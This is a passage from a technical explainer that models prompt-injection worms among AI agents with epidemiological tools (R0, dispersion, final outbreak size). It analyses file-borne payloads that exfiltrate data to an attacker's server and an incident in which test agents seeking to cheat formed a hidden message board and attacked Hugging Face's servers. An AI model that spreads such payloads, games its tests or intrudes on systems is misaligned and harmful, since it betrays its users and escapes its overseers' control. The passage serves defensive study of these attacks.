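So far contacts have been random, at least within a type. Many agents instead talk to the same few others every time. The network then has an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 wherever two agents are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Let $p$ be the expected number of successful transmissions along one link during an infection, if the agent at the other end stays susceptible. Niu and colleagues show that for agents with the same characteristics, the reproduction number is

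$$R_0 = p \times \text{the largest eigenvalue of } A.$$

In any network with two-way links, this eigenvalue is at least as large as the mean number of neighbours. The two are equal if every agent has the same number of neighbours, but the eigenvalue can be much larger if a few agents have most of the links.

A coordinating agent that exchanges messages with 100 workers, which never contact each other, forms a star network. The network has 101 agents and 100 links, so the mean number of neighbours is $200/101$, or about 2. An infected coordinator causes an expected $100p$ infections among the workers, and each infected worker causes an expected $p$ infections in the coordinator, so infections multiply by $100p^2$ over two generations, or $10p$ per generation. The largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is therefore 10, the square root of 100.

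If $p$ is 0.2, the mean number of neighbours gives an R0 of 0.4, which predicts that the payload will die out, but the eigenvalue gives an R0 of 2.

This only works if the coordinator can become infected again. Suppose recovery makes agents immune and the payload starts in one worker. That worker may infect the coordinator, which then infects about 20 of the other workers. Those workers have nobody else to infect, so the outbreak ends, but only after reaching a fifth of the population. Even when reinfection is possible, the formula overestimates the spread because some workers will send the payload to a coordinator that is still infected.

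R0 also depends on whether an agent with more recipients sends more messages. A post in a shared channel reaches everyone in it, so a larger audience means more exposures. But an agent that can send only a fixed number of messages has to divide them among its neighbours. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent makes $b$ contacts in total while infected, R0 is $qb$ on every network. In the star, each worker receives a hundredth of the coordinator's contacts, which cancels the advantage of having 100 workers.

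Niu and colleagues also tested three networks, each with six copies of Grok 4.3. They planted a false answer in one agent. Each of its neighbours saw how reliable that agent's report and its own source were, and had to choose between them. Over 36 tasks, the agent with the false answer misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. In every network, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the false answer. The model followed the displayed reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the test's design effectively fixed the adoption rate, and the results mostly check the arithmetic.

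The seed had already reached all the other agents, its five neighbours. It misled 1.67 of them on average, but they had nobody left to mislead. In such a small group, a seed can infect more than one agent on average without the infection spreading any further.

### The projection in *AgentWorm*

*AgentWorm* takes its success rates from trials between agents and projects them onto 40,000 OpenClaw instances. The projection gives very different values for what looks like the same quantity, depending on the formula. With five contacts and 5% recovery per cycle, the SIS threshold ratio is the 21 to 32 mentioned earlier, while the plain product $cq/g$ would be between 40 and 84. In the figures, "R0" means contacts times success rate, without dividing by the recovery rate.

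| Calculation | Formula | 40% success | 63% success | 84% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the figures | $cq$ | 2.0 | 3.15 | 4.2 |
| Threshold ratio in the paper | $\ln(1+cq)\,/\,[-\ln(1-g)]$ | 21.4 | 27.7 | 32.1 |
| Plain product | $cq/g$ | 40 | 63 | 84 |
| Distinct agents infected by a seed with five fixed peers | $5q/(q+g-qg)$ | 4.65 | 4.86 | 4.95 |

The figures are labeled with the number of new infections per cycle, which doesn't account for how long an infection lasts. At a recovery rate of 5% per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average.

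The logarithms in the threshold ratio convert probabilities per cycle into continuous rates. If no agents recovered, one infected agent would become $1+cq$ infected agents after a cycle. A population that grows continuously at rate $\beta$ multiplies by $e^\beta$ per cycle, so the paper sets $\beta = \ln(1+cq)$. Similarly, a continuous recovery rate of $-\ln(1-g)$ leaves a fraction $1-g$ of agents infected after one cycle. At the overall success rate of 63%, these rates are 1.42 and 0.051, and their ratio is 27.7.

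The continuous and round-based versions start almost identically. The number of infected agents grows by a factor of 3.94 in the first cycle of one and 4.10 in the other. Their reproduction numbers differ, at 27.7 for the continuous version and 63 for the round-based one, because in continuous time an agent infected partway through a cycle can infect others before the cycle ends. Each agent then needs to cause fewer infections to produce the same overall growth. Both numbers are calculated correctly under their respective timing assumptions.

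With such high values, the choice makes little difference to the long-run projection. The SIS formula gives 96% of agents infected with the ratio from the paper and 98% with the plain product. The choice matters much more near the threshold. With one contact per cycle and half of all infected agents cleaned each cycle, *AgentWorm* finds that the worm dies out, because the ratio is 0.70. The plain product is 1.26, which would leave about 21% of agents infected. The results differ because the continuous version exposes newly infected agents to clean-up straight away, while the round-based one lets them make contacts first. Whether sparse contact stops the worm therefore depends on when the clean-up happens, which the trials did not measure.

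A larger problem is that *AgentWorm* does not specify whether "five peers per cycle" means five new peers each cycle or the same five every time. If the peers are new, an agent that stays infected for 20 cycles meets 100 of them and could plausibly infect 63. If they are fixed, it can infect at most five distinct agents, however long it stays infected.

The last row of the table comes from following one link. In each cycle the payload crosses to a susceptible peer with probability $q$. If it doesn't, the sender gets another chance with probability $1-g$. The probability $P$ that it ever crosses therefore satisfies $P = q + (1-q)(1-g)P$, which gives $P = q/(q+g-qg)$. At 63% success that is 0.97 per peer, or 4.86 of the five. For every infected agent after the seed, one of the five peers is the agent that infected it, which leaves four others and an average of 3.9 new infections. (A peer that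 recovers can catch the payload again, so the number of infections can exceed five even though the number of distinct agents can't.)

These differences would affect a plan for stopping the worm. Suppose operators isolate the tools of a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of agents, which makes those agents immune. The reproduction number falls to $R_0(1-f)$, and to bring this below 1, $f$ must exceed $1 - 1/R_0$. Operators would have to isolate 98% of agents if $R_0$ is 63 and 96% if it is 27.7. With five fixed peers and no reinfection, an $R_0$ of 3.9 would require 74%. Current coverage may be far below all of these levels. *AgentWorm* examined 82 readable configuration files from public repositories and found none with this kind of isolation switched on, although only 14 of the collected files came from active deployments.

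The success rates are probably too high for real networks. The paper acknowledges that ordinary messages would dilute the payload's influence, people might notice a suspicious request, and some operators would have changed the default settings. But a moderately lower success rate would still leave the plain product above 1 in the fast-mixing version of the model. With five new contacts per cycle and 5% recovery, $q$ would have to fall below $0.05/5$, or 1%, to bring the product below 1. The strongest warning text the researchers tested cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

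### The case against R0

Li, Blakeley and Smith? (2011), in *The Failure of R0*, argue that R0 is flawed in almost every important way. They show that a single malaria model gives many different values of R0 depending on how it is calculated, and that these values share only the threshold at 1. They also note that a disease can persist when R0 is below 1 and die out when it is above 1.

R0 is ambiguous for malaria because the infection alternates between people and mosquitoes. A compromise can alternate between two kinds of agent in the same way. Suppose coordinators contact only workers and workers contact only coordinators. Each infected coordinator infects eight workers, and each infected worker infects an average of 0.5 coordinators. Each infected coordinator therefore leads to 8 × 0.5 = 4 more infected coordinators after two generations. Diekmann and colleagues would take the square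 root and report an R0 of 2 per generation. They note that the malaria researcher MacDonald used the full product, 4.

Both values are above 1, and they always fall on the same side of it, but they lead to different plans. Using $1 - 1/R_0$, an operator would immunise half of the agents with one value and three quarters with the other. Each answer is right for a different intervention. Immunising half of all agents reduces transmission at both steps and brings the outbreak to the threshold. An operator who can immunise only workers must immunise three quarters of them to reach it. R0 is still useful, but this difference is a good reason to state which cases it counts and to recalculate it for the intervention in question.

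Diekmann and colleagues conclude that an infection cannot persist when the reproduction number is below 1, but their proof assumes that the infection never spreads faster than the simple calculation for an almost entirely susceptible population would predict. This assumption could fail for AI agents. An agent might reject a claim from one other agent but accept it from five, so a single seed would die out while a large outbreak could sustain itself. For such a population, a simulation that always starts with one seed would not reveal the danger.

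Li and colleagues don't insist on abandoning R0, but they ask anyone who uses it to give the method of calculation, the model's assumptions, and evidence that the number is a threshold. For agents, these details should include the test for infection and whether contacts are new or repeated.

R0 also contains no information about speed. Diekmann and colleagues complain that people often call it a rate, when it is a number of cases per case and has no unit of time. In the round-based model, the growth factor per round at the start of an outbreak is

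$$1 + cq - g = 1 + g(R_0 - 1).$$

With an R0 of 4 and $g = 0.25$, the number of infected agents grows by 75% per round and doubles in less than two rounds. With the same R0 and $g = 0.01$, it grows by 3% per round and takes about 23 rounds to double. If a round lasts an hour, the operators have little more than an hour to react before the first outbreak doubles, and nearly a day before the second does.

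## Estimating the reproduction number from records of who infected whom

The formulas so far need values for $c$, $q$ and $g$. If nobody knows them, an analyst can count infections directly, provided the logs show who infected whom. The analyst notes when each agent became infected and which agent infected it, then counts how many others each one went on to infect. The result is a tree that starts from the seeds. A small invented outbreak with one seed, A, looks like this:

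| Agent | Infected at step | Infected by | Others it infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (seed) | 2 |
| B | 3 | A | 2 |
| C | 5 | A | 0 |
| D | 9 | B | 1 |
| E | 12 | B | 0 |
| F | 20 | D | 0 |

The six agents caused five infections, an average of 0.83. The average over a complete tree is always below 1, however many agents the payload reaches, so this figure doesn't show that the outbreak was dying out from the start. Every infected agent except the seeds has exactly one parent, so the average is the number of infected agents minus the number of seeds, divided by the number of infected agents.

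The analyst therefore has to average over agents that became infected at around the same time. A, B and C, infected by step 5, caused four infections, so the early reproduction number is 1.33. For D, E and F, infected later, the reproduction number is 0.33. The tree also gives the generation intervals, which are the times from an agent's own infection to each infection it causes. These are 3, 5, 6, 9 and 11 steps, with a median of 6.

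### Assistants linked only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* is the most detailed use of this method on language-model agents. Its largest simulations have 30 people, each with a personal assistant that runs in OpenClaw and keeps its own private memory. The users make about 190 requests to read, write or edit files over as many as 60 time steps. The assistants are linked only through these files. Each run starts with three poisoned files, held by three users who are far apart in the network. The researchers ran each of three such populations once with each of four models, using a payload that an automated search had tuned to the model.

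These outbreaks needed outbound network access. An infected assistant wrote the attacker's goal into a new document from memory and sent the document to the attacker's server, which returned it with a fresh copy of the full payload. Copying errors therefore didn't build up from one assistant to the next. OpenClaw allows this traffic by default, but an operator who blocked unknown hosts would stop this version of the attack.

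The researchers tested a version without the server on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in populations of at most 12 agents. The payload, including the instruction to spread it, reached 21% of assistants on average. It infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop (an assistant infected through another assistant's file) in 30% and reached a third in 12%. Most of the loss came from infected assistants leaving the payload out of what they wrote, which happened in 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third.

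So the payload can spread without the server, though apparently much less well. It is hard to say how much less, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not one of the four models in the main experiments and the search for a payload was modest. The researchers did not calculate a reproduction number for this version.

For the large simulations with the server, they dated each infection to the first step at which an assistant saved the goal to memory or wrote an infected document. As the parent, they took the author of the last file the assistant had read from an already infected agent. If that file was one of the original poisoned files, the assistant had no parent among the agents. The trees gave these results:

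| Model | R, infected by step 15 (number of agents) | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion $k$ | Median generation interval | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 9 steps | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 steps | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 steps | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 steps | 90–100% |
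| All four | 1.66 (103) | – | 0.79 | 10 steps | 60–100% |

With every model, agents infected early on infected more than one other agent on average. The differences between models are much less certain. A single Kimi-K2.6 agent infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would fall from 2.12 to about 1.4, close to the other models' values. Of the 318 agents that became infected, 32 were seed agents, so averaging over all infected agents instead of only the early ones would have given an R of at most about 0.9.

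The longest chains were seven or eight hops long with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and three to eight with GPT-5.6 Luna. For Kimi-K2.6, the paper gives a range of five to seven hops in one place but describes an eight-hop chain in another.

The generation interval mostly reflects the users' schedule. With 190 requests spread over 30 assistants and 60 steps, each assistant acts on average once every nine or ten steps, which is almost exactly the median interval. If users made the same requests twice as fast, the interval would halve and R would stay the same.

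### Fewer susceptible agents, and runs that end

By step 20 of the large simulations, the payload had reached 28% of agents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 36–43% with the other models. An agent infected at step 10 typically causes its infections around step 20, so even the early figures are effective reproduction numbers and probably lie below R0. If 60% of agents are still susceptible and agents mix at random, an early R of 1.6 corresponds to an R0 of about 2.7. This correction is rough because each assistant exchanged files with three to nine others and could run out of susceptible partners well before the population did.

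The falling number of susceptible agents also helps explain why infections grew roughly linearly, at about one new agent every two steps. Another reason, according to the researchers, is that assistants rarely read infected files. But going from three initially infected agents to all 30 takes only a little over three doublings, so an exponential phase would have been hard to see in any case.

Agents infected late have a separate problem, which is that the run ends before they can infect anyone. Statisticians call such records right-censored, meaning that the true count is at least as high as the observed one. Suppose the generation interval has a median of 10 steps and an agent becomes infected 10 steps before the end. On average the log will contain only half of the infections it would have caused, so an observed 0.8 stands for 1.6. The simplest remedy is to leave out late infections, and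 the researchers report no R for agents infected after step 30. The runs lasted at least 51 steps, so an agent infected at step 30 had 21 more, and three quarters of the observed intervals were no longer than 16. (The observed intervals are themselves too short on average, since a run of 51 steps cannot contain an interval of 60.)

Censoring affects the depth of chains even more. In the smaller simulations, with 3–12 agents and 10–20 steps, 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains were still going when the run ended or had no one left to infect. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that a chain that has reached one hop goes on to the next:

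$$\hat p = \frac{\text{further hops made}}{\text{further hops made} + \text{chains that really stopped}}.$$

For example, suppose ten chains make 30 further hops in total, four stop by themselves, and the end of the run cuts off the other six. The estimate is $30/34 = 0.88$. Counting all ten chains as having stopped by themselves would give $30/40 = 0.75$.

The estimates were 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They are not reproduction numbers, because a chain counts as continuing whether its last agent infects one other agent or ten. A value below 1 therefore does not mean that the outbreak shrinks.

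These estimates also depend on a rule for deciding when a chain has stopped. The researchers treated a chain as unfinished if its deepest hop came within three steps of the end of the simulation, because 90% of the observed delays between hops were three steps or shorter. Epidemiologists use similar rules. *Dining-Out Behavior as a Proxy for the Superspreading Potential of SARS-CoV-2 Infections* counted a COVID-19 cluster as unfinished if it had a new case in the previous 11 days. Changing the window to two or four steps moved the agent estimates by at most 0.04. But short simulations cannot reveal long delays, and in one of the large simulations the infections descended from a single poisoned file stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. The three-step rule may therefore have counted some chains as dead that could have resumed when someone opened a file.

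### Several possible infectors

Suppose an assistant reads an infected file by agent A at step 4, another by agent B at step 12, and saves the payload at step 13. *Share-Borne AI Virus* would credit the infection to B, who wrote the last infected file the assistant read. One could also split the infection equally between A and B, or weight their shares by how plausible the timing is. The choice changes how many infections each agent is credited with, but not the total. If A became infected early and B late, crediting B lowers the early R and raises the later one. Splitting the credit makes infections look more evenly distributed among the agents that caused them than they were.

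This ambiguity would matter little if agents took up the payload at first exposure. The researchers found that 256 of the 286 infected non-seed agents had read no known infected file before the one that infected them. However, the AI judge had examined the parent file for only 24 of the attributed links. It found 23 of those files infected, which supports the attribution rule, but agents may have read other infected files earlier that the judge did not examine. The true share of agents with only one possible infector could therefore be well below 90%.

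A file can also keep infecting readers long after its author wrote it. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps, and those agents and their descendants made up most of the outbreak. In the tree, all 14 infections count as the author's, although resetting the author's memory at step 6 would have prevented none of them.

In another run, an assistant read one of the original poisoned files and didn't take up the payload, but three others later read the same file and did. Those three and the agents infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. The three count as new introductions and don't add to any agent's total, so an R calculated per agent leaves out the file that caused most of the outbreak.

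### Estimating R from the growth rate

Sometimes the logs show when agents became infected but not who infected them. Epidemiologists often lack the same information early in an outbreak, and *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* notes that they often estimate R from the exponential growth rate instead. Jacco Wallinga and Marc Lipsitch gave the general method in 2007.

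Let $n(t)$ be the number of new infections at time $t$, and let $w(\tau)$ be the share of an agent's infections that it causes at a time $\tau$ after its own. Today's new infections come from agents infected at various times in the past, so

$$n(t) = R\int_0^\infty w(\tau)\,n(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If infections grow exponentially at rate $r$, then $n(t-\tau) = n(t)\,e^{-r\tau}$. Dividing both sides by $n(t)$ gives

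$$R = \frac{1}{\int_0^\infty w(\tau)\,e^{-r\tau}\,d\tau}.$$

For a model that advances in rounds, a sum replaces the integral. In the earlier example with $c = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$, infections grow by a factor of 1.75 per round, and the share of an agent's transmissions that occur $j$ rounds after it was infected is $0.25 \times 0.75^{\,j-1}$. Dividing each share by $1.75^{\,j}$ and adding the results gives 0.25. R is the reciprocal of this sum, 4, which matches $cq/g$.

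The shape of $w$ can matter as much as its average. Analysts usually assume a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape $a$ and a rate $b$, for which *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula equivalent to $R = (1 + r/b)^a$. Suppose infections double every five steps, so that $r = 0.139$, and the mean generation interval is 10 steps:

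| Shape of the generation interval | R |
|---|---|
| Exponential ($a = 1$, many short intervals and a few long ones) | 2.4 |
| Gamma with $a = 4$ | 3.3 |
| Always exactly 10 steps | 4.0 |

An analyst who assumed the wrong shape for the interval distribution could misestimate the reproduction number by a factor of 1.7, even with perfect data on growth. Some methods assume a shape implicitly. According to *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Bettencourt and Ribeiro's method assumes an exponential distribution, though real intervals can have heavier or lighter tails.

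Measuring the interval from logs also introduces bias. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the correct interval for the formula from the intervals found by contact tracing. If infections double every five steps, twice as many agents were infected five steps ago as ten steps ago, so tracing back from current cases finds too many recent infectors. This makes the measured intervals too short and the estimate of R too low.

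Fixed contacts also shorten the observed intervals, because an agent that keeps contacting the same partners can infect each of them only once, and later contacts with them cause no new infections. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* notes that the Wallinga–Lipsitch equation uses the interval for a randomly mixing population.

With a human disease, researchers can often take the interval from an earlier study. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* used a mean of 3.3 days obtained this way. No such value exists for AI agents, because their interval changes with the schedule of the system they run in.

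The method also fails when growth isn't exponential, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. New infections occur there at a constant rate of one every two steps, so $r$ is zero and the formula gives an R of exactly 1 throughout. But the trees show an R of 1.66 early on and less than 1 later.

### Dispersion and the chance of dying out

Two payloads with the same $R$ can behave very differently if one spreads evenly and the other depends on a few prolific agents. In 2005 James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues introduced the dispersion parameter $k$ to describe this variation. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that in their model each individual has its own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean $R$, and chance determines the actual number. The number of infections per individual then follows a negative binomial distribution with variance $R +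 R^2/k$. When $k$ is small, most individuals infect nobody and a few infect many. If $k$ is very large, everyone has the same expected number, so the distribution becomes a Poisson and only chance makes the actual numbers differ.

To see how $k$ affects the chance that an outbreak dies out, let $s$ be the probability that the infections started by one agent eventually end, in a population large enough that susceptible agents never run short. If the agent infects $m$ others, all $m$ of their lines must also end, which has probability $s^m$. Averaging over $m$ gives

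$$s = \left[1 + \frac{R}{k}(1-s)\right]^{-k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = e^{-R(1-s)} \text{ for Poisson spread.}$$

The probability that a single-seed outbreak dies out is the smallest solution $s$ between 0 and 1. With $R = 2$ and $k = 1$, the equation becomes $2s^2 - 3s + 1 = 0$, which has solutions 0.5 and 1, so half of these outbreaks die out. The other cases need trial and error, but their solutions are easy to check by substitution. Poisson spread gives $s = 0.20$, since $e^{-2 \times 0.80} = 0.20$, and $k = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.89$, since $(1 + 20 \times 0.11)^{-0.1} = 0.89$.

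| Spread with $R = 2$ | An infected agent infects nobody | One seed dies out | All of three seeds die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 20% | 1% |
| $k = 1$ | 33% | 50% | 13% |
| $k = 0.1$ | 74% | 89% | 71% |

Seeing no outbreak in 20 releases of a single seed does not establish that R is below 1, because with $R = 2$ and $k = 0.1$ this would happen about one time in ten ($0.89^{20}$). High variation can also make R seem to be above 1 when it isn't, since *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that it allows large outbreaks even when R0 is below 1.

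In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. The 53% is weaker evidence of uneven spread than it seems, because the average over the whole tree was at most about 0.9 infections per agent, and a Poisson distribution with that average would have 41% of agents infecting nobody. The few agents that infected 12, 16 and 19 others are better evidence. Each was the most widely read agent in its run. Agents with many readers were no more likely to catch the payload, though. Among agents that had at least five turns, it reached 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few.

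GPT-5.6 Luna showed no such concentration, and none of its agents infected more than three others. Screening the files of the most widely read agents would therefore probably help less with Luna than with Kimi-K2.6. But each $k$ comes from only three runs, and one agent strongly affects the value for Kimi-K2.6.

The end of a run can also distort $k$, because agents infected late have little time to infect others and so look like non-spreaders. Limiting the estimate to agents infected before a chosen step is better than dropping every agent that infected nobody, which also removes the real non-spreaders. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that leaving out cases that infected nobody raised estimates of $k$ about tenfold. Among agents infected by step 30 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% infected nobody and the top 20%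 caused 62% of the infections, so most of the unevenness in spread was real.

These simulations can't show how often an outbreak would die out. With the pooled values of R and $k$, the equation gives an outbreak a 64% chance of dying out if it starts from one seed and 26% if it starts from three. At 26%, about three of the 12 runs should have died out. None did, most likely because the researchers designed the schedules to prevent it, with several separate routes to every agent.

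### The Hugging Face intrusion

All of these methods assume that infections pass from agent to agent. Nobody has established how far that was true in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, an OpenAI-run test in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research produced it after six days at OpenAI.

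The 700 or so attackers were 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. The standard formula for final outbreak size would turn 58% into an R0 of 1.5, but only by assuming that every attacker except the first few caught the idea from another. The same 700 attackers could have arisen in quite different ways:

| How 700 agents came to join | Seeds | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
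| Each decided on its own, for the same reasons | 700 | 0 |
| One agent's post persuaded all the others | 1 | 699 for the first agent, 0 for the rest |
| Each recruited two more until few were left | 1 | 2 at first, then falling |

A common cause could easily have led many agents to the board. About 95% of them ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and while looking for a way to cheat, they reached the same software repository, where they found the board. OpenAI also launched agents in batches, and many more joined as new batches started on 10 and 11 July, so the number of board members would have risen on those days even if no agent had influenced another. The agent that founded the main board also acted independently, unaware that others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

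The attack itself looks more like contagion. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in. The overall figure of 58% is a poor estimate of how readily an exposed agent joined, because the 1,200 agents include some that were not on the board when the attack spread.

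Hundreds of agents would have been very unlikely to turn to the same target within hours if they had not been reading the same board, but that doesn't identify a parent for each of them. METR had AI agents tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. The tags showed that 97 wanted information about the test's scoring system, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers. The researchers did not check these tags closely. If the tags are about right, most recruits were pursuing a goal they already had, using a method they had read about. An analyst could treat the agent that found the method, the one that posted it or the author of the last message each recruit read as the parent. Each choice would give a different R and a very different $k$.

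The transcripts can sometimes show whether an agent copied a practice from another agent or came up with it independently. Agents on the board began creating personal mailboxes, and METR traced how the practice started. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Some hours after that, an agent inspected a newly created mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. Only the last case is clearly transmission, and a count of mailboxes over time would not have distinguished it from the other two.

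Doing the same for 700 attackers would require finding out what each one had read before its first hostile action. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times, which leaves the order of closely spaced events uncertain. A large share of the agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Any agents they would have recruited after that are missing from the data, as they would be in a simulation that ends too soon.

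Even with a complete reading history, a comparison group would still be necessary. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never used the board. The rate at which agents with the same model and the same kind of task attacked Hugging Face without seeing the board would show how much of the 58% would have occurred without contagion. METR could not make that comparison because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or of the intrusion.

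## Final outbreak size

One example of a final outbreak size is the share of message-board agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was 58%. Final outbreak size is easier to measure than the reproduction number because the analyst doesn't need to know which agents infected which others.

Final outbreak size counts every agent that was ever infected, so it can differ greatly from prevalence, which counts only current infections. In the earlier example with an R0 of 4, a large outbreak in the SIR model eventually infects 98% of agents, but prevalence at the end is zero. In the SIS model, prevalence settles at 75%. About 19 of the 25 susceptible agents then catch the payload in each round, so after a few more rounds nearly every agent has been infected at least once, although a quarter are clean at any moment. An SIS outbreak in a large population may also outlast the simulation,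 in which case the best available figure is the fraction of agents infected at least once by a stated round. The 95–97% that *AgentWorm* projected is a prevalence.

The final size also does not measure damage. The attacker's goals in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ranged from making assistants believe that the user prefers Coca-Cola to making them repeatedly run software of the attacker's choice. When the researchers used only security-critical goals in the smaller simulations, the payload's reach fell from 38% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and from 98% to 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants. A somewhat larger outbreak can also do much more damage. In the 30-agent simulations, outbreaks reached 60–80% of Luna assistants, which sent an average of 29 documents to the attacker's server, and 90–100% of GPT-OSS-120B assistants, which sent an average of 73.

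### The final-size relation

In the SIR model with random contacts, R0 alone determines the size of a large outbreak. *Flow Redirection for Epidemic Reaction-Diffusion Control* (2022) credits the formula for this size to Kermack and McKendrick, who published it in 1927. The formula is easiest to derive by considering how an agent escapes infection, and *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) interprets it the same way.

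Suppose that a fraction $z$ of $N$ agents is infected by the end. Each of these $zN$ agents makes an average of $R_0$ contacts that would infect a susceptible agent, which gives $R_0 zN$ such contacts in total. Each contact has a probability of $1 - 1/N$ of missing any particular agent. An agent escapes only if all of them miss, and in a large population the probability of this is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{R_0 zN} \approx e^{-R_0 z}.$$

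But the fraction of agents that escape is also $1 - z$, so

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}.$$

Because $z$ appears on both sides, the usual method is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. For an R0 of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at 0.797. (Zero is always a solution too, but above the threshold it describes an outbreak that never took off.)

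| $R_0$ | Long-run SIS prevalence, $1 - 1/R_0$ | SIR final size, $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.3 | 23% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% |

An SIR outbreak infects more than $1 - 1/R_0$ of the agents. The number of currently infected agents peaks when that fraction has been infected, because each infected agent then causes one new infection on average. The number falls after the peak, but the remaining infected agents still infect others.

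The table also shows that final size is a poor way to compare very contagious payloads. Raising R0 from 3 to 4 adds about four percentage points, or one agent in a population of 30. Near the threshold, however, a small error in R0 greatly changes the predicted size.

Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, gives a version for outbreaks in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population is infected at the start:

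$$1 - z = (1 - \varepsilon)\,e^{-R_0 z}.$$

An agent escapes infection only if it is not a seed and no later contact infects it. In Britton's example, 1% of the population is infected at the start, and the outbreak infects a further 58.3% if R0 is 1.5 but only 0.9% if R0 is 0.5.

### Small outbreaks below the threshold

When R0 is below 1, the mean number of agents infected per seed, $1/(1 - R_0)$, is more useful than a fraction of the population. But most outbreaks are much smaller than this mean. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, gives a general formula for the probability that an outbreak infects exactly $j$ agents. If the number of infections per agent follows a Poisson distribution, it becomes

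$$P(j) = \frac{e^{-jR_0}(jR_0)^{j-1}}{j!}.$$

With an R0 of 0.8, 45% of outbreaks infect no agents beyond the seed and another 16% infect only one other agent. About 21% infect more than five agents, and these raise the mean outbreak size to 5. A researcher who ran ten simulations could easily miss the larger outbreaks and underestimate the mean.

The formula $1/(1-R_0)$ also assumes that infected agents rarely contact agents that are already infected. In a population of 100 with one seed and an $R_0$ of 0.95, Britton's equation gives a total of about 10 infected agents, half the 20 that the formula gives.

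### Why identical runs end so differently

Above the threshold, runs with identical settings tend to split into two groups. According to Britton, an outbreak in a large population either dies out early or reaches roughly the size that the final-size relation predicts. Chance can end an outbreak while only a few agents are infected, but it matters much less once many agents are spreading the payload.

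Suppose R0 is 2, there is one seed, and the number of infections each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution. Then 20% of outbreaks die out early, by the calculation in the previous section. The other 80% infect about 80% of the population, so the mean over all runs is about 64%, although hardly any run ends near that figure.

The mean becomes even more misleading when a few agents cause most of the infections, which corresponds to a small dispersion $k$:

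| Spread with $R_0 = 2$ and one seed | Chance of a large outbreak | Size of a large outbreak | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| $k = 1$ | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| $k = 0.1$ | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The size in the third column stays the same because the final-size relation depends only on the average number of contacts per infected agent, if all agents are equally likely to receive those contacts. One release in nine would compromise most of the population, but someone who saw only the mean of 9% might conclude that the payload spreads poorly.

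Researchers should report the number of runs, the chance of a large outbreak, the typical size of large outbreaks, and the cutoff for counting an outbreak as large. If a histogram of final sizes has two clear groups, any cutoff between them will do. In a small population, there may be no gap between the groups. With 30 agents and an R0 of 1.3, for example, a large outbreak would infect about 13 agents on average, and many would be small enough to resemble outbreaks that died out early. When there is no clear gap, it is better to publish the whole distribution. Runs that stop while the payload is still spreading need a separate count because their final sizes are unknown.

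In the smaller simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, outbreak size varied too widely for an average to describe it well. Luna's average was 38% of assistants infected, but individual simulations ranged from none to all, even with the same workload. The version of the attack without a server infected no assistants in most runs, but an average of about 55% in the others.

### Testing the formula on the file-sharing simulations

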